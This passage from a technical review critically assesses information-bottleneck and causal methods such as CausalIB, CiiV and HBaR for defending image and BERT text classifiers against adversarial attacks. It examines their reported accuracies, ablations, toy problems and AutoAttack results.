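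### CausalIB, step by step

Hua and colleagues' own method, CausalIB, starts from VIB. VIB averages over the random codes it draws for each image and ignores the differences between them. Hua and colleagues treat the differences as information, with the Gaussian noise in the feature layer as the instrument. The x of the linear model is now the network's internal features instead of the pixels. For each training image, the procedure is roughly as follows:

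1. Compute the features and the output without noise.
2. Draw several noise values r₁, r₂ and so on, and compute the output for each.
3. For each draw, subtract the output without noise and divide by the noise: slopeᵢ = (y_rᵢ − y) / rᵢ. In the linear model, this equals w·c.
4. Add up the differences between the slopes for all pairs of draws, and add the total to the VIB loss.

The full objective is:

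minimise −I(Z;Y) + βI(Z;X) + γ Σ ‖slopeᵢ − slopeⱼ‖

The sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j, and γ sets the strength of the causal penalty. Hua and colleagues write α for the compression weight and β for the causal weight. The first two terms stand for the usual VIB bounds.

The last term penalises differences in slope, which is the change in output divided by the size of the noise. Suppose that noise of 0.1 raises an output by 0.2, a slope of 2. If noise of 0.2 raises it by 0.4, the slope is again 2 and there is no penalty. If noise of 0.2 raises it by 1.0 instead, the slope is 5, and the loss penalises the difference of 3. The penalty therefore favours networks whose output changes in proportion to the noise. In the linear model, all the slopes are equal however large the style term b is, so the penalty can have an effect only because real networks are not linear.

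CiiV intervenes on the image, using masks that produce recognisable partial views, whereas CausalIB intervenes on the features. Hua and colleagues considered the features a more sensible place to intervene, given how deep networks learn. Tang and colleagues had decided against CausalIB's two main ingredients, adding noise and subtracting one output from another, because noise added to an image has no clear meaning and subtraction can produce conflicting gradients that make training hard.

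Hua and colleagues argue that their noise fully meets the two conditions for an instrument. It seems to meet the second, since it can affect the output only through the features. The first is less certain if the noise comes from VIB's own sampling. The random draw is independent of style, but VIB multiplies it by a standard deviation that the encoder computes from the image, and that number could depend on style.

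### What CausalIB adds to VIB

Hua and colleagues tested CausalIB on small networks, using a three-layer fully connected network for MNIST and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, for CIFAR-10. The attacker could see the network's weights and had a perturbation budget of 50/255 (about 0.2) on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD |
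|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.11% | 0.0% | 88.06% | 0.12% |
| VIB | 98.70% | 41.84% | 91.93% | 22.81% |
| CiiV | 97.94% | 48.48% | 89.50% | 33.62% |
| CausalIB | 98.85% | 53.71% | 91.76% | 35.89% |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 93.92% | 69.84% | 85.39% | 61.20% |

CausalIB beat VIB by about 12 points on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10 and kept nearly all of VIB's clean accuracy. That closes about two-fifths of the gap between VIB and adversarial training on MNIST and a third of it on CIFAR-10. CiiV, which has no bottleneck, also did better than VIB on both data sets. This is what one would expect if misleading features, rather than a lack of compression, limited VIB's robustness.

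On Fashion-MNIST, the causal methods again did better than VIB, which scored only 3.98% under PGD. CausalIB reached 14.06%, slightly below CiiV's 15.01% and far below the 41.87% of adversarial training. CausalIB compares best under the one-step FGSM attack, where its 81.07% accuracy on MNIST was higher than the adversarially trained network's 78.31%.

The robust accuracies are probably too high. Korshunova and colleagues reduced the accuracy of VIB networks on MNIST to zero at almost the same budget by restarting PGD from many random points, so the 41.84% for VIB may largely reflect a search that stopped too early. CausalIB's lead could then mean that its adversarial examples are rarer or only that they are harder to find. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered CausalIB's robust accuracy to 28.7%.

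The figures for adversarial training are also odd. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained AlexNet scored 61.20%, while Mądry and colleagues' much larger network scored 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at the same budget. The attack may have been weaker than usual, perhaps because of its step size, which would mean that every number in that column is inflated. On MNIST, however, the 69.84% for adversarial training is far below what the method can achieve, since Mądry and colleagues' convolutional network scored 93.2% under 40-step PGD at the larger budget of 0.3.

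Hua and colleagues list four shortcomings of their method:

- On harder data sets, the causal penalty lowers clean accuracy further than VIB does. The difference on CIFAR-10 is tiny, but on CIFAR-100 a ResNet-34 fell from 70.10% without a defence to 56.48% with VIB and 52.58% with CausalIB. (Its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%, 12.77% and 24.85% respectively.)
- They had to choose the two weights by trial and error.
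- A linear causal model cannot describe every situation accurately, because deep networks are highly nonlinear.
- Adversarial training is still clearly more robust on CIFAR-10. They suggested combining the two.

### Combining causal corrections with adversarial training

Most of the same researchers followed up that suggestion in a journal paper, *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* (Yan, Hua and colleagues, 2025). They kept the diagnosis and the instrumental variable but tested the method, CausalIB, more widely. They added Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, as well as convolutional networks. They report that CausalIB improves robustness with both ordinary and adversarial training, and present it as a module that others can add to an existing network.

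The gain on top of adversarial training is the most important of these results, because a useful supplement has to improve on the best available defence. The gains from earlier causal methods vary widely. CausalAdv added 1.6 to 2 points under AutoAttack. CiiV added 11 points, which put Tang and colleagues' ResNet-18 at 54.21%, above the 52.11% that Kuang and colleagues later reached by distillation from a robust teacher. But CiiV scored much lower when Hua and colleagues tested it, so CausalAdv's smaller gain is the safer guide to how much a causal method can add.

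*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) uses instrumental variables to study why adversarially trained networks still make mistakes under attack. One model estimates the causal features in an adversarial example, while a competing model searches for the alterations that would most disrupt the estimate. The estimated causal features were closely related to correct predictions, and training defended networks to use them improved robustness.

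Spurious correlations also affect some forms of adversarial training. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang et al., 2025) studied "inverse" adversarial training, which uses perturbations that make a network more confident in the right answer. Zhang et al. found that this training led networks to overfit irrelevant background features, and that correcting this bias improved both robustness and generalisation. This supports Hua and colleagues' belief that spurious features reduce robustness. But the problem is not limited to the bottleneck, so spurious features alone may not explain why bottleneck networks are so much less robust than adversarially trained ones.

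## Whether the bottleneck can tell robust features from non-robust ones

Hua and colleagues argued that the bottleneck's gains are limited because it compresses robust and non-robust features together. The mathematics mostly supports this explanation, since the objective contains no measure of how far an attacker must move the input to change a feature. The explanation is harder to assess for trained networks, because they only approximate the objective and two research groups have reported bottlenecks that seem to separate the two kinds of feature.

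### Rescaling and averaging

Suppose a faint pattern raises some pixel values by 0.01 in pictures of cats and lowers them by 0.01 in pictures of dogs. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.03) can reverse this pattern, but not one 20 times stronger, with shifts of 0.2. Yet a code that records the pattern has the same I(Z;Y) and I(Z;X) in both cases, because reversible rescaling leaves mutual information unchanged. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, therefore called the standard objective "blind" to stretching or squeezing of the input.

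VIB does not remove this problem. Its fixed prior sets a scale for the code, as Pensia and colleagues point out, but not for the image. If someone rescales a feature of the image, the encoder can undo the change by adjusting its first-layer weights, so the lowest achievable loss stays the same. Scale may still affect training. Networks usually start with small weights, so a feature with a wide range moves the code further at first, and the network may learn it sooner. That could favour robust features, but the preference would come from the training procedure, not the bottleneck.

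Mutual information is also an average over the data, whereas an attacker looks for the worst point near each image. If a code for two equally common classes indicates the wrong class for one image in a thousand, it loses only about 0.011 bits of information about the label. But its robust accuracy is zero if each of the remaining images lies within ε of a region where the code is wrong.

### A problem that the ideal bottleneck solves

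Korshunova and colleagues built a toy problem with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1, and two features:

- x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 10 when the label is +1, and between −10 and 0 when it is −1. Its sign always gives the label, so it carries 1 bit.
- x2 lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. It carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

x1 is a much more robust feature than x2, because an attacker with a budget of 1 can reverse the sign of x2 for every input, but can reverse the sign of x1 only for the 10% of inputs where x1 lies between −1 and 1.

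The sign of x1 is also the feature that the objective favours. Recording it alone scores −1 + β, where lower is better, while recording the sign of x2 alone scores −0.531 + β. Recording both scores −1 + 1.469β, because the sign of x2 then adds 0.469 bits about the input and nothing about the label. For any β between 0 and 1, the ideal bottleneck therefore keeps only the sign of x1, which gives the right label on every clean input and on 90% of attacked ones.

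The VIB network that Korshunova and colleagues trained did not find this solution. It had a code of two numbers and trained for 1,000 steps on fresh batches of 1,024 points, but it still relied partly on x2, so changing x2 by 1 in either direction could make it misclassify a point. They measured this weakness on test points from the sparse regions of the data, where x2 points to the wrong label, rather than searching for the worst perturbation of each input. Since x1 still indicates the right label there, errors on these points show that the network relies on x2.

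They did not know the cause, but suggested gradient descent, the approximate loss and the competition between its two terms as possibilities. Another possibility is that a smooth encoder cannot turn x1 into a sharp yes or no near zero, so x2 provides useful extra evidence there. Whatever the reason, the objective ranks the codes correctly in this problem, so better optimisation could in principle fix the failure.

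### The same problem with the reliabilities swapped

The ideal bottleneck selected x1 because it was more reliable, not because it had a wide range. It would select x2 if the ranges stayed the same but the reliabilities were swapped, so that the sign of x2 always gave the label and the sign of x1 gave it 90% of the time. Korshunova and colleagues did not test this hypothetical case.

| Code | Score, original | Clean | ε = 1 | Score, swapped | Clean | ε = 1 |
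|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x1 | −1 + β | 100% | 90% | −0.531 + β | 90% | 81% |
| Sign of x2 | −0.531 + β | 90% | 0% | −1 + β | 100% | 0% |

The ideal bottleneck now keeps x2 and gets every attacked input wrong. A classifier that used x1 alone would be right on 90% of clean inputs and 81% of attacked ones, but it scores lower on the objective at every β between 0 and 1. Better optimisation would only bring the network closer to the fragile solution. If x2 ranged from −100 to 100 instead, the code that keeps x2 would be right on 99% of attacked inputs, and its score would not change.

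The swapped problem assumes that the correct label stays the same when an attacker reverses x2. Without that assumption, the attacker could be said to have produced a genuine example of the other class. Korshunova and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own problem, where even a small perturbation may change the correct label. The assumption holds for photographs, where a dog with a faint cat-like pattern added is still a dog, however well the pattern predicted "cat" in the training data.

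Korshunova and colleagues also tried a problem from earlier robustness research that resembles the swapped case. One feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 100 features are very noisy, each with an average of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers expected compression to make VIB focus on the single reliable feature. VIB was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier, but oddly only when its noise was switched on at test time.

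However, a simple calculation shows that the objective favours the 100 noisy features over the single one. The sum of the noisy features has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so a one-bit code based on it carries 0.985 bits about the label. A code based on the single feature carries 0.714 bits, and the compression penalty is the same for both. Yet a perturbation of 0.6 per feature reverses all the noisy features and leaves the sign of the single one intact. VIB's advantage in this test probably came from something else, perhaps the noise itself.

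HBaR replaces mutual information with HSIC, which does depend on the scale of the input. But the dependence can run the wrong way. With linear kernels, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the features and the code. In the original toy problem, that is about 25 for the sign of x1 and about 16 for the sign of x2, so the penalty is larger for the robust feature. (HBaR uses Gaussian kernels, for which the numbers would differ.)

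### How well real non-robust features predict

The swapped problem matters for photographs because their non-robust features predict the labels of new images fairly well, as the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed. A bottleneck that discarded these features would lose information about the label, and the objective penalises that loss.

Their other main experiment did remove non-robust features. They recorded the output of an adversarially trained network's second-to-last layer for each training image. For each one, they altered a randomly chosen image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same output at that layer, and gave it the training image's label. Any feature that the robust network did not use should then reflect the random image and so be unrelated to the label.

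An ordinary network trained on these images, without any attacks, had good accuracy both on clean test images and under attack. When Ilyas and colleagues built the images with an ordinary network instead of a robust one, a network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. So filtering out non-robust features works. However, the filter was a network that had already learned from attacks with a particular budget, and a bottleneck has no comparable source of information about which features are fragile.

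Other researchers have questioned how much non-robust features explain. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features, so a network trained on them learns nothing useful about normal images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their account does not exclude other causes of adversarial examples. Gabriel Goh pointed out that their definition of useful, non-robust features also includes mixtures of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the networks in their experiments could not have learned to classify normal images from such mixtures.

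A bottleneck would be well suited to Goh's mixtures. The useless part takes up bits without predicting anything, so the penalty pushes the network to drop it and keep the robust part. Compression may therefore remove the fragility that comes from sensitivity to details irrelevant to the label. It offers much less against Nakkiran's examples if they depend on how a network treats inputs that never occur naturally, because the objective does not measure behaviour on those inputs.

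### Sorting the units of a trained network

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, used a bottleneck to sort features that a network had already learned. They trained the network adversarially, froze its weights, and added Gaussian noise to each unit in its last convolutional layer. For each image, they adjusted the noise in each unit to minimise the cross-entropy with the true label plus β times an information penalty. They called a unit robust if the noise it could tolerate exceeded a threshold, and non-robust otherwise.

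They then passed only one group of units to the rest of the network. The table gives accuracies for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, using groups chosen from the clean version of each image.

| Units passed on | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.73% | 44.71% | 40.32% |
| Robust only | 99.87% | 99.38% | 99.85% |
| Non-robust only | 34.82% | 20.64% | 13.66% |

The apparent near-perfect defence in the middle row depends on a sorting procedure that uses the true label of each image. The choice of units can therefore leak the label to the network, which probably explains why a subset of units classifies clean images 20 points better than the whole network. A real classifier wouldn't have the label, and under attack it wouldn't have the clean image either.

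The sorting seems to reflect a real difference between robust and non-robust units. Kim and colleagues designed an attack that increases the network's sensitivity in a chosen group of units. Accuracy fell to 27.4% when the attack targeted the non-robust units and to 35.9% when it targeted the robust ones. They also generated images that strongly activate each group and found recognisable objects in both, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had described non-robust features as incomprehensible to people.

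This is still weak evidence that a bottleneck can find robust features by itself. The network had already learned from adversarial examples, and the procedure measures tolerance to noise inside the network, not to changes in the image. The result also depends on β, since above β = 5 the "robust" units of some networks became less accurate than the "non-robust" ones.

### A bottleneck for text

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, claimed more directly that a bottleneck filters out non-robust features during training. They inserted a layer like VIB's between the language model BERT and its classifier. They tested it on film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and news stories (AGNEWS) with four attacks that replace words or alter their spelling, changing at most 15% of the words. One attack, TextFooler, finds the words that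 matter most to the prediction and replaces them with words of similar meaning.

The table gives accuracies without and with the bottleneck. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the numerical representation of each word.

| Data | Clean | TextFooler | TextFooler, both trained with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2% → 93.3% | 25.3% → 37.6% | 29.5% → 40.4% |
| AGNEWS | 94.5% → 94.2% | 9.1% → 68.6% | 13.6% → 70.8% |
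| IMDB | 91.5% → 91.5% | 0.8% → 52.2% | 38.3% → 64.3% |

These gains are far larger than any that researchers have confirmed for images under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy barely changed. When Zhang and colleagues lifted the 15% limit on SST-2, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 5.6% without the bottleneck and 21.1% with it. The attacks query the classifier repeatedly, so misleading gradients are not a concern. Random codes could still disrupt such an attack if the layer adds noise at test time, as apparently happened with Square Attack on the face classifiers that Torp and colleagues tested.

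The evidence that the layer removes *non-robust* features is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues deleted each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct label fell. They rescaled these drops and summed them over the words whose sentiment matched the whole sentence's. On sentences altered by TextFooler, the total was 4.6% with the bottleneck and −7.9% without it. They concluded that the bottleneck network relies more on robust features.

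That conclusion has two problems. The score tends to rise with accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues note, and the bottleneck network was right on 37.1% of these sentences, compared with 2.7% for the other network. The score also measures reliance on *relevant* words, which may be fragile. In one of their examples, the bottleneck network correctly focuses on "joyless", which is the kind of word TextFooler would look for and replace.

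The experiment may show that compression removes sensitivity to irrelevant input, since the ordinary network was sensitive to words such as "perhaps" and "the". This reading fits the effect of β on SST-2, where robustness first rose with β and then fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very narrow bottleneck also discards robust features. If the penalty could single out non-robust features, it should remove them first and the robust ones last. HBaR's ablation had already given a reason to doubt that less dependence on the input means more robustness.

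### Adding sensitivity to the objective

Pensia and colleagues dealt with the missing distances by adding a third term:

minimise −I(Z;Y) + βI(Z;X) + κΦ(Z|X), where Φ(Z|X) = E[‖∇ₓ log p(z|x)‖²]

Φ is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of codes changes as the image changes, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. (They write γ for the compression weight and β for κ.) If the code is a·x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, then Φ is a². A feature with ten times the range needs a tenth of the weight a to produce the same code, so Φ is a hundred times smaller, while the mutual information is the same.

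The new objective corrects the swapped toy problem. Suppose the code is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) and −1 otherwise, with w = 20 for x2 and w = 2 for x1. The two codes are then equally sharp relative to the range of their features and keep the same amount of information about the input. The x2 code carries 0.78 bits about the label and the x1 code 0.45. But Φ is 10 for x2 and 0.1 for x1, so the robust feature, x1, scores better under the new objective once κ exceeds about 0.034.

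Pensia and colleagues also proved that a limit on Φ puts a limit on I(Z;X), so a code that is insensitive to the image must also be compressed. They therefore suggest that one could drop the compression term. But a compressed code can still be sensitive to the image. For example, the sign of x2 is only one bit, but it changes abruptly at zero. This asymmetry is a good reason to think the original defence started from the wrong quantity.

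The penalty is an average over images and depends on the gradients at those images, not on the worst point in the ball around each one. Pensia and colleagues derive a lower bound on the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same under every small L2 perturbation, but the bound includes an error term that is negligible only for small ε. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, which is probably too large for that term to be negligible.

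A network could also satisfy the penalty by being flat at the training images and changing sharply a little further away, which makes gradient attacks fail. FGSM is therefore a poor test of this method, but Pensia and colleagues used it on MNIST, with ε = 0.1. A one-layer network without the penalty had 14.31% accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack rose as they increased κ, but clean accuracy fell.

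The method in Zhai and Zhang (2021), *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, sounds closer to adversarial training than it is. "Adversarial" here refers to the way they estimate I(Z;X). A second network, T, tries to distinguish real pairs of images and codes from mismatched ones, and its success gives an estimate of the mutual information:

I(Z;X) = max over T of { E[T(x, z)] − log E′[e^T(x, z)] }

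E averages over real pairs and E′ over mismatched ones. The encoder learns to lower the estimate while T learns to raise it. The images are unperturbed and the quantity is still mutual information, so the argument about rescaling still applies.

Sensitivity enters Zhai and Zhang's method only through a shortcut that saves computation. They estimate the information about only the pixels with the largest gradients, which they choose as the most informative. The code is also most sensitive to these pixels, so the method may work partly as a crude sensitivity penalty. However, information about some of the pixels is at most the information about all of them, so reducing it does not guarantee, as VIB's upper bound does, that the network has compressed the whole image.

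On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the new method scored 72.1% under FGSM, compared with 16.4% for VIB and 36.1% for dropout. But on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, dropout, which has no bottleneck, did better than the new method (46.5% against 41.8%). The other attacks were DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and a targeted version of FGSM. Without tests against PGD or AutoAttack, these results cannot show whether the networks are robust.

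Zhai and Zhang also found that robustness peaked at the value of β where further compression begins to remove information about the label. Compression mostly removes irrelevant details up to that point, but beyond it predictive features have to be removed too. Nothing in the objective favours removing the fragile ones first.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) change the compression term itself in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, arguing that the standard version "compresses indiscriminately". They want networks to rely on synergy, which is information available only from several inputs together. For example, if a label is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses is heads, neither toss alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. Their replacement term averages, over all the inputs, the information about the network's output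 that each input gives by itself and that all the others give without it.

Westphal and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST under FGSM attacks of different strengths. The standard compression term barely differed between strengths, while their new term stayed high when the attack had a budget of 1 and fell quickly when the network learned normally. But an attacker with a budget of 1 can erase any digit, so the new term may have stayed high only because the network could not learn. Like the standard term, it does not change when a single pixel is rescaled, so it cannot replace a measure of distance. Westphal and colleagues used it to monitor networks and did not test it as a defence.

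### Spurious features are a different category

In Hua and colleagues' causal graph, style is both spurious and easy to attack. But Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) that adversarial training, which discourages reliance on non-robust features, can increase networks' reliance on spurious ones.

They first explained this with a linear model that predicts y as a weighted sum θ·x. Under the worst perturbation, its squared error becomes:

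(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)²

For an L2 attack, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an L∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values. Suppose a spurious feature closely tracks a core feature, which actually determines the label. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature alone makes ‖θ‖ equal to 1 in both cases. Splitting that weight equally between the two features lowers ‖θ‖ to 0.71 for L2 attacks but leaves it at 1 for L∞ attacks. L2 adversarial training therefore favours using the spurious feature as well, because the attacker then has to spread the budget over both.

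Unlike the bottleneck, adversarial training against L∞ attacks responds to a feature's range, but it does not respond to whether the feature is spurious. If the spurious feature has three times the range of the other, it needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so adversarial training favours it.

Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. In one test, they measured how much accuracy fell when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. The drop was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained on L2 attacks and five of the ten trained on L∞ attacks. For a ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In another test, all ten L2 networks and six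 of the ten L∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when land birds and water birds were shown on mismatched backgrounds instead of matching ones.

They also showed that a spurious feature can make a network more robust. They gave most CIFAR-10 images in the first five classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a slight green one, and kept the same pattern in the test images. The more reliable the tint, the higher the network's accuracy under attack. The difference in accuracy between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images.

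Hua and colleagues may have had other spurious features in mind than backgrounds and tints, and Moayeri and colleagues accept that fainter spurious features may still cause adversarial vulnerability. But identifying a non-robust feature requires information about what the attacker can change, while identifying a spurious one requires information about which correlations would break in other settings. The bottleneck objective uses only the joint distribution of images and labels in the training data, which doesn't provide either kind of information.

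## Whether causal corrections remove the non-robust features

The bottleneck objective does not specify which features an attacker can change or which ones cause the label. Causal corrections are meant to make up for this. Hua and colleagues' CausalIB adds noise to a network's features and penalises uneven responses to it. A later method, CausalDiff, uses an image generator to separate the factors that cause the label from everything else. Both raised measured robustness, but the evidence that they did so by removing non-robust features is weak.

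### What the noise can reveal

To be a valid instrument, the noise in CausalIB must be independent of style and must affect the network's output only through the network's features. It meets the second condition. The first hardly matters here because each slope comes from comparing the same image with and without noise, so style stays the same even if the size of the noise depends on style.

The slope describes how the network responds to a feature, not what causes the true label. Style may influence the true label, but it affects the network's output only through the features. Suppose a network computes c + 2s, where c is a content feature and s is a style feature. Adding noise to s gives a slope of 2, which correctly estimates how s affects the *output*. This is exactly the reliance on style that Hua and colleagues want to remove, but the estimate doesn't show that it is unwanted. Measuring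 an effect on the true label would require altering real images and asking people what they now show.

Another, more general obstacle is that images and labels alone do not show which features determined the label. Suppose two datasets contain identical images and labels, but shape determined the label in one, where colour was only correlated with it, and colour determined the label in the other. CausalIB would train the same network on both, because adding noise inside the network provides no information about how the images were produced.

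A method can overcome this only by assuming something about what causal features look like. For CiiV, which applies masks to the image, Tang and colleagues explicitly assume that causal features are global structures that change consistently from mask to mask, while adversarial patterns are local and break up under masking. They acknowledge that this covers only fragile confounders. Their masks are not meant to remove other spurious features, such as a keyboard that often appears next to a monitor. Adding Gaussian noise to the feature layer involves no comparable assumption.

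### What the penalty rewards

CausalIB's penalty depends only on the differences between the slopes, not on how large the slopes are. The conclusions below follow from the formula, although Hua and colleagues do not draw them.

Take a single feature z. If the output is y = 5z, every noise value gives a slope of 5, so the penalty is zero. It is also zero for y = 500z, where a tiny change in the feature swings the output. And it is zero whether z records the shape of a dog or a faint pattern that an attacker can erase. Now let y = z², with z = 1:

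- Noise of 0.1 gives a slope of (1.21 − 1) / 0.1 = 2.1.
- Noise of −0.2 gives a slope of (0.64 − 1) / (−0.2) = 1.8.

The loss penalises the difference of 0.3. For any smooth function f and small noise values:

slopeᵢ − slopeⱼ ≈ ½ f″(z) · (rᵢ − rⱼ)

The slope f′(z) cancels, leaving only the curvature f″(z). The loss therefore penalises a network for responding nonlinearly to a robust feature, but not for responding linearly to a non-robust one.

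Real networks have many features, each with its own noise value, but the formula divides by a single r, which Hua and colleagues take to be the intensity of the noise. If their code also divides by a single r, the penalty depends on the steepness of the network's response as well. With y = 3z₁ + z₂, noise of 0.1 on z₁ alone gives a slope of 3, and the same noise on z₂ alone gives a slope of 1, so the loss penalises a difference of 2. The network can lower this penalty by responding less to both features. On either reading, the penalty favours a smoother response, regardless of which features cause the label.

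### Smoothing as a rival explanation

Smoothing could account for CausalIB's gains without any causal selection. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had already tested a smoothing penalty by itself. They noticed that adversarial training makes the loss surface around each image much less curved, and asked whether low curvature was the reason for the robustness or only a by-product. To find out, they trained networks on clean images with this penalty:

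(1/h²) · ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here v is a direction in which the loss curves strongly, and h is a short distance. The penalty is large if the gradient changes a lot over that distance.

Their theory explains why this should help. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the answer changes. Let g be the gradient at the image and ν the largest curvature, and assume that the loss is roughly quadratic nearby. The smallest L2 perturbation that changes the answer is then at least:

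(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this distance is 0.5 when ν = 4, and it approaches 1 as the curvature disappears.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A WideResNet reached 41.4%. CausalIB's 35.89% with AlexNet is in the same range, so smoothing alone can produce gains of this size under this attack.

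The question remains open because the two methods differ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues smoothed the network's response to pixels, whereas CausalIB smooths its response to features deep in the network. Their ResNet-18 also lost almost 14 points of clean accuracy, while CausalIB lost almost none compared with VIB.

Noise may account for part of the gains too. Hua and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the images and has neither a bottleneck nor a causal term. It scored 22.23% under PGD on CIFAR-10, about the same as VIB's 22.81%.

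### CausalIB's ablations

Hua and colleagues trained MNIST networks with different compression weights β and causal weights γ. The table gives accuracies on clean digits and under 20-step PGD at 50/255.

| β | γ | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.11% | 0.0% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 98.41% | 38.98% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 94.62% | 16.88% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 97.46% | 50.42% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 98.85% | 53.71% |
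| 0.05 | 0.2 | 96.39% | 49.69% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 93.56% | 29.30% |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 92.69% | 20.49% |

The bottleneck alone gives more than twice as much measured robustness as the causal term alone. Together they score 53.71%, slightly less than the sum of their separate scores (55.86%). Two ordinary regularisers that each help a little could give the same result. The causal term's 16.88% may also include some benefit from noise, since the network in the first row appears to have none.

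Raising γ to 1.0 reduces PGD accuracy to 20.49%, well below that of the bottleneck alone. Hua and colleagues explain that too heavy a penalty harms the classifier. But clean accuracy falls by only 6 points between γ = 0.05 and γ = 1.0, while accuracy under attack falls by 33. If the penalty removed non-robust features, a heavier one should bring the two accuracies closer, even if both fell.

The gain also depends on β. VIB did best at β = 0.01, presumably the setting behind its 41.84% in the main comparison. When Hua and colleagues added a causal term at the same β, trying four values of γ between 0.01 and 1.0, the networks scored between 28.73% and 34.41%. The causal term therefore seems to have made the network less robust at VIB's best setting.

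### AutoAttack and the sanity checks

Hua and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with the same 8/255 budget as PGD. The table gives accuracies under PGD and then AutoAttack for three architectures.

| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 22.81% → 18.60% | 27.47% → 25.60% | 27.38% → 26.58% |
| CiiV | 33.62% → 26.33% | 42.30% → 33.14% | 43.66% → 34.20% |
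| CausalIB | 35.89% → 28.7% | 43.11% → 34.32% | 43.05% → 34.66% |

Under AutoAttack, CausalIB still leads VIB by 8 to 10 points, which is the best evidence that the causal term helps. But AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, lowers the causal methods' accuracy much more than VIB's. It removes about a quarter of CausalIB's lead with AlexNet and nearly half with the two larger networks, so the PGD results overstated the benefit. Hua and colleagues' adversarially trained AlexNet also scored suspiciously well under PGD (61.20%), but they did not report its accuracy under AutoAttack.

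On MNIST, CausalIB scored 95.10% under AutoAttack, but that test used a perturbation budget of 8/255, less than a sixth of the 50/255 used for PGD. Even the undefended network scored 56.01% at the smaller budget. The AutoAttack result therefore does not confirm CausalIB's 53.71% under PGD.

To rule out gradient obfuscation, Hua and colleagues list four checks:

1. Accuracy is higher under FGSM than under PGD.
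2. Accuracy is higher under black-box attacks, which do not use the network's own gradients, than under white-box attacks, which do.
3. Accuracy is higher under a weak attack (FGSM) than under a strong one (PGD).
4. With a very large budget, accuracy falls to the level of guessing or below.

The first and third checks are the same. CausalIB barely passes the second: on CIFAR-10, it scored 36.02% under black-box PGD and 35.89% under white-box PGD, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Access to the gradients should help an attacker a lot, so such close scores are a warning sign. VIB fails the check for FGSM, scoring 39.40% under the black-box attack and 41.89% under the white-box one.

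### Attacks on networks that behave randomly

CausalIB uses random codes, as VIB does. If the noise stays on at test time, a gradient computed from one draw may point in a poor direction for the next. Attackers usually address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging the gradient over many draws before each step. Hua and colleagues give the budgets and step counts of their attacks but do not mention averaging or say whether the noise was on.

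Averaging over more random draws can make an attack much stronger. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a different randomised defence and tests it against attacks using 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by 5.82 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 lowered it by 6.34 points at 8/255, so the attack had not yet converged. These figures do not carry over to CausalIB, but the drop of about 19 points is larger than CausalIB's lead over VIB.

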